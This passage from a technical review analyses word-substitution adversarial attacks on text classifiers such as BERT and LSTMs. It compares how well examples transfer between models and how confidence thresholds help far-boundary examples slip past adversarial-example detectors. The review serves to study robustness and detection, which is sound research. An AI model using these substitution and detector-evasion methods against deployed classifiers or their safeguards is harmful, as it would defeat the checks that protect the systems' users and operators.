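LimeAttack's text says that accuracy fell from 80.7% to 58.5% for the convolutional network and from 78.0% to 58.4% for the LSTM. The starting figures are probably swapped, because the paper's own list of models gives 78.0% for the convolutional network and 80.7% for the LSTM. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which used the same networks from Jin and colleagues, also gives the figures in that order. If so, accuracy fell by 19.5 points for the convolutional network and 22.3 for the LSTM. Dividing each drop by the corrected starting accuracy gives rough transfer rates of 25% and 28%.

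These are sizeable drops for such small changes. MR reviews average 18 words, so a 10% limit allows only one substitution in a typical review. TextFooler changed about 13 words in an average IMDB review, but its examples, also built against BERT, lowered the accuracy of similar networks by only about 5 points. The share of words changed was about 6% in both cases.

The comparison is not well controlled, because both the attacks and the datasets differ. LimeAttack also succeeded on fewer than a third of the texts, and a review whose classification flips when one word changes may be easy to flip on any model. Some of the substitutions may have changed the meaning, since people classified 200 of the examples with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 81.2% on the originals.

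Changes in meaning can account for much more than that. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested attacks built on one model against five others, using a small sample of film-review sentences. The attacks fooled the other models on 65–78% of the sentences, counting a sentence if any of its altered versions worked. When a version also had to pass a check that the correct label still applied, the range fell to 17–39%.

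### Local search: fewer changes and better transfer

Liu, Lu and colleagues' attack is score-based, so it can measure the progress that HQA-Attack and LimeAttack have to guess at. It starts from the original text and considers three kinds of change in each round:

- **insertion:** replacing an original word with a substitute;
- **deletion:** putting an original word back;
- **exchange:** swapping one substitute for another.

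The attack makes whichever change most increases its objective, which is either the probability of a chosen wrong label or one minus the probability of the correct label. It stops at the first success, or when no single change would improve the objective.

HQA-Attack and local search can both restore original words. HQA-Attack does this to recover the original wording, even though it reduces the margin, while local search restores a word only if that raises the objective. In the invented example, local search would restore "story" but leave "everywhere" in place.

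Liu, Lu and colleagues also prove that if the search runs until no change helps, it reaches at least half of the best possible objective value, provided that substitutions have diminishing returns and at least one word has more than two substitutes. Diminishing returns held for only one of the 300 texts they checked, and without it the bound is weaker. In one case where they let the search run to the end, it came close to the best possible score. The algorithm could therefore be useful for producing confident mistakes, but in the main experiments it stopped as soon as it succeeded.

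The transfer test compared local search with particle swarm optimisation (PSO), which improves a population of candidate texts over many rounds. Both searches used the same substitutes and stopped when the source model predicted the chosen wrong label. This is the same as a label flip when there are two labels, but stricter on SNLI, which has three. BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

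| Dataset, source → target | Target accuracy on ordinary texts | Words changed: PSO | Words changed: local search | Target accuracy on examples: PSO | Target accuracy on examples: local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BiLSTM → BERT | 90.8% | 4.28% | 3.50% | 80.7% | 77.5% |
| IMDB, BERT → BiLSTM | 89.1% | 4.12% | 3.83% | 82.9% | 79.4% |
| SST-2, BiLSTM → BERT | 90.3% | 8.99% | 8.92% | 69.5% | 64.3% |
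| SST-2, BERT → BiLSTM | 83.8% | 8.12% | 7.88% | 63.4% | 59.1% |
| SNLI, BiLSTM → BERT | 89.6% | 11.76% | 11.85% | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| SNLI, BERT → BiLSTM | 84.4% | 11.69% | 11.67% | 51.6% | 49.7% |

Local search transferred better in all six comparisons, by 1.9 to 5.2 points, and changed fewer words in five of them. The smallest gaps could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all six went the same way. The two searches' success rates on the source models were within two points of each other, so local search probably didn't benefit from an easier set of texts.

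A change in meaning doesn't seem to explain the advantage either. Human judges found that, in a sample of SST-2 examples built against BERT, 78% of those from local search and 79% of those from PSO kept their correct label.

This is good evidence against a general rule that smaller changes transfer worse, and it shows that the search method can affect transfer when the acceptance test stays the same. The number of changed words does not explain the difference well, because the largest gain in transfer came on SST-2 with BiLSTM as the source, where the two searches changed almost the same share of words.

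The pattern appears to reverse between datasets, as SNLI had both the highest share of words changed and the largest drop in accuracy. But that share depends heavily on text length. Twelve per cent of a 17-word text is two words, while 4% of a 75-word review is three. The tasks also differ, and adversarial examples made from sentence pairs transferred more easily in Jin and colleagues' TextFooler experiments too.

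### Changed words and margin are different things

The HQA-Attack, LimeAttack and local search papers all report the share of words changed, but none reports the margin. Liu, Lu and colleagues could easily have recorded it, because their attack reads the source model's scores at every step.

The number of changed words is a poor measure of the margin. In the invented example, replacing "prettily" with "gorgeously" cut the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 without changing the number of altered words. If replacing "gripping" with "grasping" added 3.4 by itself, the margin would be 1.0 after one change.

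An attack that stops at the first flip may even reach a larger margin with fewer changes. If the margin starts at −2.4 and each substitution adds 0.5, the label flips after five substitutions, with a margin of 0.1. If each substitution adds 1.5, the label flips after two, with a margin of 0.6. Local search always takes the change with the largest effect, so it may tend to overshoot further than PSO. That could explain its better transfer, but checking this would require the missing margins.

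The number of changes might still matter when the margin is the same. Suppose a target has the same starting margin of −2.4, but its response to each substitution varies randomly around the source's, with a standard deviation of half the effect. If one word adds 3.4, the source margin is 1.0 and the chance of fooling the target is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.0}{0.5 \times 3.4}\right) \approx 72\%$$

If five words add 0.68 each, the source margin is still 1.0, but differences between the models partly cancel out:

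$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.0}{0.5 \times 0.68 \times \sqrt{5}}\right) \approx 91\%$$

With a source margin of 0.1, the same calculation gives about 53% for one changed word and 57% for five. Extra changes therefore help much less when the source model is barely fooled. The calculation assumes that the target's responses to different words vary independently, and that the search hasn't picked words for effects specific to the source model. Such overfitting would lower all four figures.

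## The 2021 study of transfer between model types by Yuan and colleagues

TextFooler, LimeAttack and local search were run on different datasets and models, so differences in transfer between them could come from the attacks, the datasets or the models. Yuan and colleagues removed much of that ambiguity by running the same two attacks on 63 classifiers and testing each model's examples on the others. Both attacks stop once the predicted label changes, so the study shows how much transfer can vary when the acceptance test stays the same.

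### The models, the attacks and the transfer rate

Sixty of the models combine one of ten networks with one of six kinds of input. The networks are LSTMs and BiLSTMs with one, two or four layers, and convolutional networks with one, two, four or six layers. Four of the inputs are whole words and differ only in their starting vectors, which are random or pre-trained (GloVe, word2vec or fastText). The fifth input is single characters. The sixth combines words and characters through ELMo, a pre-trained network that gives a word a different vector in each context.

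The other three models are BERT and two close relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They process text as sub-words, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into pieces.

Yuan and colleagues trained the models on film reviews from MR and on AG News, a set of about 120,000 news articles in four topics. Both attacks take their substitute words from WordNet, a database of synonyms.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced the first attack, PWWS. For each word it finds the synonym that most reduces the correct label's probability, and records that fall as $\Delta P_i$. It also records the word's saliency $S_i$, the fall when an "unknown" symbol takes the word's place. It then makes the substitutions in descending order of

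$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} \cdot \Delta P_i$$

and stops as soon as the label changes.

The second attack is a genetic algorithm (GA) from Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues' *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). It keeps a population of altered texts, 60 in their settings. To make each new text, it draws two parents at random, favouring those with a higher probability for the wrong label, and mixes their words. It then picks a word at random and swaps in the substitute that raises the wrong label's probability most. The attack ends when the best text in the population gets the wrong label, so randomness is part of its step rule but not its acceptance test.

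The attack by Alzantot and colleagues aimed for one particular wrong label, while the version by Morris and colleagues accepts any wrong label. This difference could matter on AG News. Yuan and colleagues describe a successful example as one that the source model gets wrong.

For each source model, Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts and randomly selected 500 of the successful adversarial examples. Their transfer rate $r(s,t)$ is the share of examples built on source $s$ that target $t$ misclassifies. It includes examples whose original text the target already misclassified. Two convolutional networks that Ren and colleagues trained on AG News misclassified about a tenth of unmodified articles.

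### Which differences between models mattered

Yuan and colleagues compared the factors by changing one property of the source model at a time. For example, when the target was a two-layer, word-based LSTM with random starting vectors, they measured the effect of architecture by testing it on examples from the matching BiLSTM and convolutional network. They measured the effect of word vectors by testing it on examples from LSTMs that started with GloVe, word2vec or fastText.

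They then subtracted the target's base rate, which is the transfer rate between two separately trained copies of the target model. Both rates include the target's ordinary mistakes, so the subtraction removes most of them. The table gives the average size of the remaining gap in percentage points.

| Factor changed | AG News, PWWS | AG News, GA | MR, PWWS | MR, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
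| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The factors ranked in the same order in all four columns, and tokenisation, the way a model divides text into units, had the largest effect. Some of that effect may come from pre-training, since the only models that combine words and characters use ELMo, and the only sub-word models are BERT and its relatives. But pre-training doesn't explain all of it. With PWWS on AG News, adversarial examples transferred between word-based models with random starting vectors 45.7% of the time, but between character-based models, which also had no pre-training, only 21.4% of the time.

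The gaps were far smaller with GA than with PWWS. In an earlier version of the study, *Generating Universal Language Adversarial Examples by Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability* (2020), Yuan, Zheng and colleagues suggested that GA's random changes keep it from overfitting to the source model. The 2021 paper does not include this explanation in its findings.

Another possible explanation is that GA's examples transferred less to begin with. The 2020 version reports that PWWS had higher base rates, so its transfer rates had more room to fall. If examples made on one copy of a model fool another copy only 10% of the time, switching to a worse source model can lower that rate by at most 10 points. GA and PWWS also differ in much more than randomness, so the comparison is weak evidence that a random step rule reduces overfitting.

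### Why tokenisation could matter

Yuan and colleagues found a substitution on MR that replaces "glorious" with "splendiferous". Their word counts suggest that "splendiferous" never appeared in the training reviews. A word-based model would therefore probably treat it as an unknown word, so the substitution would do little more than delete "glorious". A sub-word model might split it into "splend", "ifer" and "ous", and the first piece could still resemble "splendid". A character-based model would also receive the letters that "splendiferous" shares with "splendid". The same substitution could therefore remove a positive word from one model's input while leaving another model with evidence that the review is positive.

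An analysis in the study's 2020 version fits this account. Yuan and colleagues took a news headline beginning with "Storage" and measured how far each substitute for that word reduced the log-probability of the correct topic. Each of the twelve single-layer word-based models gave the same score to "entrepot", "storehouse", "reposition", "warehousing" and "repositing", most likely because it treated all five as the same unknown word. In one model, each of the five reduced the log-probability by 4.14, compared with 6.38 for "depot" and 1.25 for "memory". The character-based models distinguished the five words, and one gave 0.02 for "storehouse" and 0.23 for "repositing".

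Yuan and colleagues neither discuss this pattern nor test whether split or unknown words cause the failures to transfer. Their own explanation is that BERT and the character-based models spread their attention over more words, while the other models rely on a few keywords. A direct test would allow only substitutes that are in every word-based model's vocabulary and that no sub-word model splits. If tokenisation then mattered much less, rare words would be a large part of the explanation.

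More recent work shows that changing how a text is split into tokens can change a model's prediction, even when the characters stay the same. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), an attack of this kind reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters from 94% to 6.1%. When the model had been fine-tuned on randomly varied splits, its accuracy under attack was 69.6%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that robustness to unusual splits varies with the language, model and task. Neither paper measures whether differences in tokenisation stop word substitutions from transferring.

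### Transfer depends on direction

Yuan and colleagues also averaged the transfer rates between groups of models. These are some of their results for PWWS on AG News. "Word" means word-based models with random starting vectors, and "BERT family" means BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

| Source | Target: word | Target: character | Target: ELMo | Target: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 45.7% | 21.4% | 31.5% | 16.6% |
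| Character | 26.1% | 38.6% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| ELMo | 40.6% | 25.6% | 67.9% | 21.6% |
| BERT family | 34.8% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 39.6% |

Examples from the BERT family fooled word-based models about twice as often as the reverse, mostly because the BERT family is hard to fool, whichever model the examples come from. Direction mattered much less between models of similar robustness. Examples from LSTMs fooled convolutional networks 35.3% of the time, and the reverse rate was 34.3%.

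Yuan and colleagues conclude that examples built on the BERT family transfer slightly worse than others. Their figures hardly support this when examples are compared on the same target model. LSTMs misclassified 35.7% of examples from the BERT family and 34.3% of those from convolutional networks. Among sources of a different type from the target, the BERT family also produced the examples that transferred best to character-based models and to ELMo models. Within the BERT family, models with more pre-training data were harder to fool and produced slightly more transferable examples.

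The 32.8% rate from the BERT family to character-based models is consistent with the split-word explanation, since sub-word models also see parts of rare words. But a robust source could also produce more transferable examples because the attack has to change more of the text before the label flips. Under a separate limit of changing at most 30% of the words, PWWS succeeded against BERT on only 33.2% of the news articles. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would not yield the 500 successes needed for the transfer test, so the test probably had a looser limit or used more texts.

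### How the genetic algorithm chooses source models

An attacker could combine all 63 models, but every query would then require running all of them. Yuan and colleagues instead used a second genetic algorithm, separate from the GA attack, to choose a small set, or ensemble. Its population consists of candidate ensembles. It merges two good ensembles, draws a new one of the required size from the result, and sometimes replaces a member with another model from the pool. It rates an ensemble $S$ by

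$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \; \max_{s \in S,\, s \neq t} \; \min_{a} \; r(s,t,a)$$

where $T$ is the pool of models and $a$ is either PWWS or GA. For each target, the formula takes every member's transfer rate under whichever attack transfers worse, keeps the best member's figure, and then averages over the targets.

This favours members with different strengths. In a pool made up equally of word-based and character-based models, with the transfer rates from the table, two word-based sources would score about 34%, because neither does well against character-based targets. One source of each kind would score about 42%. The 2020 version chose ensembles separately for each attack, and its six models for PWWS on AG News were three word-based models, two ELMo models and RoBERTa.

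To build the examples, the attack averages the members' logits and treats the result as the output of a single source model. The acceptance test is still a label flip, but it applies to the averaged output, so it is weaker than requiring every member to be wrong. If three members have logit margins of 3.0, −0.4 and −0.5, where a positive margin means a wrong label, the average is 0.7 and the search stops, although two of the three still classify the text correctly. Members with larger logits also have more influence on the average.

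Even so, the ensembles' examples transferred better than those from single models. In some cases their success rate exceeded the average base rate, meaning that they fooled a target more often than examples built on a copy of that target normally would. Yuan and colleagues show these rates only in charts. The gains became small beyond six models. The genetic algorithm usually chose better ensembles than a senior researcher, who started with the best single source and added models that differed from it.

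The test excluded the ensemble's own members as targets, but the formula for choosing the ensemble had already used the transfer rates of the other models in the pool. An attacker facing an unfamiliar model would not have its transfer rates, so the charts probably overstate how well the method would work against it.

### Word-replacement rules and dataset bias

Yuan and colleagues then used a six-model ensemble to find substitutions that work in many texts. They call them highly transferable adversarial word replacement (HAWR) rules. For every training text $x$ with correct label $y$, they replaced one word $w$ with a synonym $\hat w$, giving a text $\hat x$, and measured the change in the ensemble's logits $g$. A rule's score is the average, over all the texts where it applies, of

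$$g_y(x) - g_y(\hat x) + \sum_{z \neq y} \left[ g_z(\hat x) - g_z(x) \right]$$

With two labels, this is exactly how much the substitution raises the ensemble's margin. To attack a new text, the method applies the highest-scoring rules first until it reaches a limit on the share of words changed. It doesn't query the target or wait for any source model's prediction to flip.

One rule for negative film reviews replaces "toilet" with "bathroom". The word counts suggest that "toilet" appeared only in negative training reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones. The words mean nearly the same thing and neither expresses an opinion, so the models seem to have learned a coincidence in the dataset. Such coincidences are common among rare words. If half the reviews are positive and half are negative, a word that appears in just two reviews has about an even chance of appearing under only one label.

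Yuan and colleagues made a second set of rules without using a model, to find out how much of the effect comes from the data alone. These rules use pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how strongly a word is associated with a label in the training texts. The table compares both sets of rules with PWWS and GA, which queried the model under attack. All four methods could change up to 30% of the words.

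| Dataset and target | HAWR | PMI rules | PWWS | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| AG News, BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| MR, all 63 models | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| MR, BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

On MR, changes based only on word counts fooled the models 79% of the time. This is strong evidence that associations in the training data account for much of the transfer in this study, where all the models for a given task were trained on the same texts. A target model trained on other reviews might not treat "bathroom" as positive.

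Not every rule exposes a bias. Replacing "average" with "mediocre", for example, makes a positive review less positive to human readers too. The high success rates also depend on changing many words. In the 2020 version, lowering the limit on changed words from 30% to 10% cut the rules' success rate from 87.0% to 54.3% on MR, and from 63.2% to 27.6% on AG News.

It is also unclear whether the evaluation used only finished texts. The 2020 version reports that the rules changed 8.4% of words in MR reviews for word-based targets and 11.1% for the BERT family. If every target received the same finished texts, these figures should be about the same, unless they cover only the texts that fooled each target. If the replacements instead stopped when the target's label changed, the attack relied on the target's output.

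Yuan and colleagues repeated the process on SNLI's sentence pairs, this time testing the rules on three models outside the pool. The rules succeeded on 72.4% of texts against ESIM, 73.8% against DecompAtt and 68.4% against XLNet. TextFooler, which queried each model about 24 times per text, had a success rate within two percentage points of the rules' in every case. SEP-Attack later used HAWR as a baseline, and CT-GAT adopted the idea of reusing adversarial changes across tasks.

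### A fixed acceptance test does not fix the margin

Every target in a row of the transfer table received examples from the same sources, so the differences along the row can't come from the acceptance test or the source margin. Examples from word-based models fooled word-based targets 45.7% of the time but the BERT family only 16.6% of the time. With gaps this large, comparing two attacks across different pairs of models reveals very little about their acceptance tests.

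Comparisons between rows are harder to interpret, because different source models may produce different margins under the same test. Yuan and colleagues don't report the margins, but Ren and colleagues give an example of how much margins can vary. They ran PWWS and four simpler attacks on one negative film review against the same convolutional network, and all five stopped when the label changed. The network's confidence in the wrong label ranged from 50.04% to 89.77%. PWWS produced the highest confidence with a single substitution, which changed the reviewer's score from "1/10" to "1/7".

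The toy model from the discussion of TextFooler allows a rough comparison of the two influences, tokenisation and source margin. Suppose examples with a source margin of 0.04 fool a character-based target 21.4% of the time. With the same invented slope of 0.8, increasing the margin to about 0.9 would raise the rate to 45.7%, the figure for a word-based target. With two labels, that increases the source model's confidence in the wrong label from 51% to 71%. A modest confidence threshold could therefore matter as much as tokenisation, but only if the true slope is anywhere near 0.8, which can't be determined from this study.

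Ren and colleagues came closer to testing what happens when an attack continues after the model's prediction first flips. They built examples from IMDB reviews on one convolutional network and tested them on two others and a BiLSTM. When each attack stopped at the flip, examples from their own attack, PWWS, transferred slightly less well than those from the other attacks to one of the convolutional networks and the BiLSTM. PWWS had changed only 3.8% of the words, while the others had changed between 14% and 22%. When every attack changed 10% of the words, PWWS's examples transferred best.

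This fits the idea that extra substitutions help examples transfer, but the 10% rule also cut the other attacks short. PWWS could have overtaken them because its examples improved, because theirs got worse, or for both reasons.

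## Requiring a confident mistake: from Carlini and Wagner to far-boundary text attacks

Ren and colleagues took their attacks past the first label flip by changing a fixed share of the words. A more direct way to rule out narrow flips is to keep searching until the source model assigns the wrong label with high confidence. This idea comes from an attack on image classifiers. In an experiment with that attack, transfer rose steadily with the required confidence.

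### Carlini and Wagner's confidence parameter

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted to defeat defensive distillation, a way of training image classifiers that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their main attack uses the network's gradients and aims for one chosen wrong label $t$. It looks for the change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ that minimises

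$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term is the size of the change, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The expression inside $f$ is the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the chosen wrong label, which is the negative of the logit margin. So $f$ falls as the margin grows, but only until the margin reaches $\kappa$ (kappa).

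Suppose $\kappa$ is 5. If the chosen wrong label has a logit of 8 and the runner-up has 6, $f$ is −2, and the attack can still lower it by widening the gap. Once the logits are 10 and 5, $f$ is −5 and can't go any lower. From then on, the attack can only improve its result by shrinking the change to the picture, so the finished example should have a margin of about $\kappa$. With $\kappa$ at 0, it lands just across the decision boundary.

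An attacker can therefore set the margin almost directly. This is much harder with text because each word substitution makes the score jump. GBDA, a later gradient-based attack on text, uses the same kind of loss.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of $f$ on pictures of handwritten digits. With the version based on the difference in logits, the attack always reached a randomly chosen wrong label. When they used the difference in probabilities instead, it succeeded on only 44% to 74% of pictures, depending on how it kept the pixel values within range. When a network is very confident, its probabilities barely respond to small changes in the input, so the gradient that the attack follows is close to zero.

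### Transfer rises with kappa

To test transfer, Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each on half of the training images. They built adversarial examples on one network, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 40, and tested them on the other. The transfer rate rose linearly until $\kappa$ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they trained the target network with defensive distillation, the rate reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

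This is good evidence that a larger source margin can improve transfer, since the attack and the pair of models stayed the same while $\kappa$ varied. It doesn't show whether the margin itself or the amount of change to the image was responsible, because reaching a larger margin requires at least as large a change. The extra change matters little to an attacker working on images, who can adjust every pixel slightly. In text, extra changes are more noticeable, and the attack may run out of synonyms before it reaches the required margin.

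The margins in this experiment were also very large. With two labels, a logit margin of 20 means the model assigns the wrong label about 485 million times the probability of the correct one. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of only 2.2, about a ninth of the way to 20. If a text classifier behaved the same way, a threshold of 0.9 would give about a ninth of the possible gain.

However, margins on different models aren't directly comparable. In the same paper, defensive distillation increased the average sum of the absolute values of a network's logits from 5.8 to 482. A margin of 20 would be huge for the undistilled network but small for the distilled one.

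Results from images may not hold for other kinds of input. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) found that gradient-based attacks on speech recognisers almost never transferred, even between two copies trained with the same data, settings and random seed.

### Far-boundary examples in text

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, added a confidence threshold to text attacks to test detectors, which are programs meant to recognise and reject adversarial examples. They noticed that existing detectors did best on texts that left the classifier nearly undecided. Attacks that stop as soon as the predicted label changes can produce many such texts, so a detector could do well by detecting only this indecision.

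To remove this shortcut, Yin and colleagues made what they call far-boundary examples. They kept each attack's other constraints and added a second condition to the label flip:

$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{F(x')}(x') \geq \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ was 0.9 for SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), Yelp and AG News, and 0.7 for SNLI's sentence pairs. These values were chosen so that, on average, the model would be about as confident in its mistakes as in its predictions on ordinary texts.

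A confidence threshold makes an attack's test for success stricter when it is required in addition to a label change. *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) instead attacked negative tweets and accepted an altered tweet if the label changed *or* the probability of "negative" fell below 0.5. Like TextAttack's ceiling on the correct label's probability, this threshold loosens the test, because a tweet can pass without a label change.

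The table shows how often three of the attacks Yin and colleagues tested succeeded against BERT, first when they stopped as soon as the label flipped and then when they had to meet the confidence threshold. BAE replaces words with others generated by BERT, and the attack by Pruthi and colleagues introduces misspellings.

| Dataset and threshold | TextFooler | BAE | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
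| SST-2, 0.9 | 95.1% → 94.8% | 58.9% → 52.2% | 36.0% → 27.3% |
| Yelp, 0.9 | 93.8% → 93.7% | 53.7% → 48.8% | 11.5% → 9.1% |
| AG News, 0.9 | 81.4% → 77.4% | 14.3% → 9.7% | 11.1% → 7.4% |
| SNLI, 0.7 | 96.7% → 91.4% | 64.0% → 51.3% | 74.4% → 50.9% |

TextFooler lost very few successes, and its search needed only slightly more queries. The average rose from 476 to 496 on Yelp and from 58.5 to 69.6 on SNLI. The weaker attacks lost more. On AG News, BAE and the misspelling attack each lost about a third of their successes.

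The success rates with the threshold are probably a little too high. An attack normally skips texts that the model already gets wrong. But if the model is wrong with only 60% confidence, the text doesn't meet the threshold, so the attack may attempt it and count a success when the confidence rises. The published success rates and after-attack accuracies fit this explanation, since together they imply that the attacks attempted about 90% of the SNLI texts in the ordinary runs and 96% in the far-boundary runs. Even if all the additional texts became successes, excluding them would lower the rates in the table by at most about three points.

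TextFooler's 94.8% success rate on SST-2 is also inconsistent with BERT's accuracy after the attack. BERT still classified 6.5% of the texts correctly, so the success rate can't have been higher than 93.5%.

The drops were largest on SNLI for all three attacks, even though its threshold was lower. One likely reason is that its sentences are short, so the attacks soon run out of words to change. Another may be that SNLI has three labels. If the search still chooses its steps by how far they lower the correct label's probability, as in TextAttack's standard goal function, it can reach 0.05 for the correct label with 0.50 and 0.45 for the others. Further steps can then barely lower the correct label's probability, but the more probable wrong label is still well below the 0.7 threshold.

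### What the detectors missed

Yin and colleagues compared several detectors, each set to wrongly flag at most 10% of ordinary texts. The table shows the share of TextFooler's examples that each of four detectors caught, again first when the attack only had to flip the label and then when it had to reach the confidence threshold. "Low confidence" flags texts on which the classifier is unusually unsure. RDE flags texts whose internal representation in the classifier is atypical for the label it chose. "Perplexity" flags wording to which a language model assigns low probability.

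| Detector | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 64.0% → 31.2% | 95.2% → 82.0% | 73.9% → 66.0% | 56.7% → 26.8% |
| RDE | 62.9% → 31.9% | 96.0% → 71.9% | 72.0% → 31.5% | 46.3% → 43.1% |
| Perplexity | 31.2% → 41.9% | 76.1% → 83.3% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 40.2% → 44.1% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% → 62.0% | 99.2% → 97.5% | 78.7% → 72.8% | 68.9% → 53.6% |

The threshold helped many examples get past the first two detectors. ADDMU, Yin and colleagues' detector, held up better because it checks whether predictions are stable. It runs the classifier several times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and measures how much the probabilities vary. It also masks random words and measures how much the classifier's confidence drops. It flags texts whose predictions are less stable than those for ordinary texts.

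The first of these measures has some bearing on transfer, because a network with a few parts switched off is like a slightly different model. Used alone, it caught 54.4% of TextFooler's far-boundary examples on SST-2, compared with 51.9% of the ordinary ones. On AG News the figures were 90.7% and 82.0%, while on Yelp and SNLI it caught a slightly smaller share of the far-boundary examples than of the ordinary ones. Even when the classifier was confident in its mistake, small changes to the network often made its probabilities vary more than they would for an ordinary text. Some of that confidence may be specific to the source model. This is only weak evidence, because the probabilities can vary without changing the label, and a separately trained target differs from the source in many other ways.

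Yin and colleagues showed that text attacks can reach high confidence and that the resulting examples evade some detectors, but they did not measure transfer between models. They attacked both BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and AG News, so testing each model's examples on the other would be a simple extension. TextFooler would suit this test well because it succeeds on nearly as many texts with the threshold as without it, so filtering out the hard texts could explain very little of any increase in transfer.

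### How much a threshold might help

The toy model from the discussion of TextFooler gives a sense of the possible benefit. It sets the target's margin to $0.8m - 0.5 + e$, where $m$ is the source's logit margin and $e$ is random variation between models. The slope of 0.8 is invented, so the table also includes results for a slope of 0.125. With that slope, the transfer rate would be about 98% at a source margin of 20, roughly as in Carlini and Wagner's experiment.

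| Source's confidence in the wrong label | Logit margin | Transfer, slope 0.8 | Transfer, slope 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 32% | 31% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 57% | 35% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 90% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | over 99% | 53% |

A threshold of 0.9 almost triples the transfer rate with the first slope but adds only ten percentage points with the second. We can't tell from the digit networks which slope is closer for text classifiers, whose logits may be on a different scale. The transfer rate depends so much on the slope that we shouldn't treat the 90% figure as a forecast.

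The table also exaggerates the benefit because it starts from a confidence of 0.51, and many attacks overshoot the boundary even when they stop at the first flip. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, report that when TextFooler succeeded, BERT's average confidence in its mistakes was 78% on SST-2, 65% on Yelp, 68% on SNLI and 59% on AG News.

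The difference between SST-2 and Yelp supports the earlier suggestion that a single substitution overshoots further in a short text. Both datasets have two labels, but SST-2's sentences average about 19 words and Yelp's reviews about 153. If every SST-2 example had the average confidence of 78%, the toy model with a slope of 0.8 would already give a transfer rate of about 70%. Requiring a confidence of 0.9 would then add 20 points instead of 58.

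### The costs of asking for more

A strict test also accepts fewer examples. On SST-2, the threshold lowered the misspelling attack's success rate from 36.0% to 27.3%, so the transfer rate would have to rise by about a third to make up for the lost examples. Suppose all the ordinary examples had stopped at a confidence of 0.51 and all the far-boundary ones at 0.9. The threshold would then raise the number of texts that fool the target from about 12 to 25 per hundred if the slope were 0.8, but leave it at about 11 if the slope were 0.125.

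The threshold may also require more changes to each text. Yin and colleagues give an example from AG News about Cisco investing $12 million in a Japanese research centre over five years. Replacing "company" with "firm" flipped the label with 63% confidence. The far-boundary version reached 95% by changing "announced" to "mentioned", "years" to "decades" and "center" to "centre". These changes keep the article's topic but alter the timescale of the investment.

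An attack can sometimes make the classifier more confident in the wrong label without changing more words. In a headline about Spike TV's "Video Game Awards", changing "Video" to "tv" flipped the label with 57% confidence. Under the stricter test, the search instead changed "Game" to "play", which flipped it with 90% confidence. But an attack that has to choose words for their effect on the classifier has less freedom to choose those that best preserve the meaning.

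Yin and colleagues found little loss of quality overall. People rated from 1 to 5 how well the altered texts preserved the original meaning. The average rating fell from 3.96 to 3.90 on SST-2 and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp. These ratings cover 50 examples from each of three attacks and leave out AG News and SNLI, where the threshold was harder to reach.

The perplexity detector, however, caught more of TextFooler's and BAE's examples on all four datasets when the attacks used the threshold. On AG News, for instance, the share of BAE's examples it caught rose from 30.9% to 45.5%. The threshold therefore seems to have made the wording less natural in ways that the ratings didn't reflect.

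A change in meaning would be especially misleading in a transfer experiment. One of BAE's supposed successes on SST-2 changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen", which makes the sentence negative to people as well. Any competent model should classify it as negative, probably with high confidence. The example would then pass a strict acceptance test on the source model and be counted as transferring to every target, even though the models had classified it correctly.

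Yin and colleagues asked people to label the sentiment of altered texts. On SST-2, people agreed that the sentiment had changed in 60% of the BAE examples that the team's detector, ADDMU, missed, but only 14% of those it caught. For TextFooler, the figures were 36% and 13%. When a model's prediction is confident and stable, the attack may often have changed the correct answer. A confidence threshold could favour these texts and so raise the measured transfer rate without exposing any weakness that the models share. An experiment on thresholds would need people to check the labels of the accepted examples, preferably without knowing which test accepted each one.

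### Why 0.9 can be a weak requirement

A classifier's confidence is informative only to the extent that the classifier is calibrated. When a calibrated classifier gives labels 90% probability, about 90% of those labels are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their probabilities suggest.

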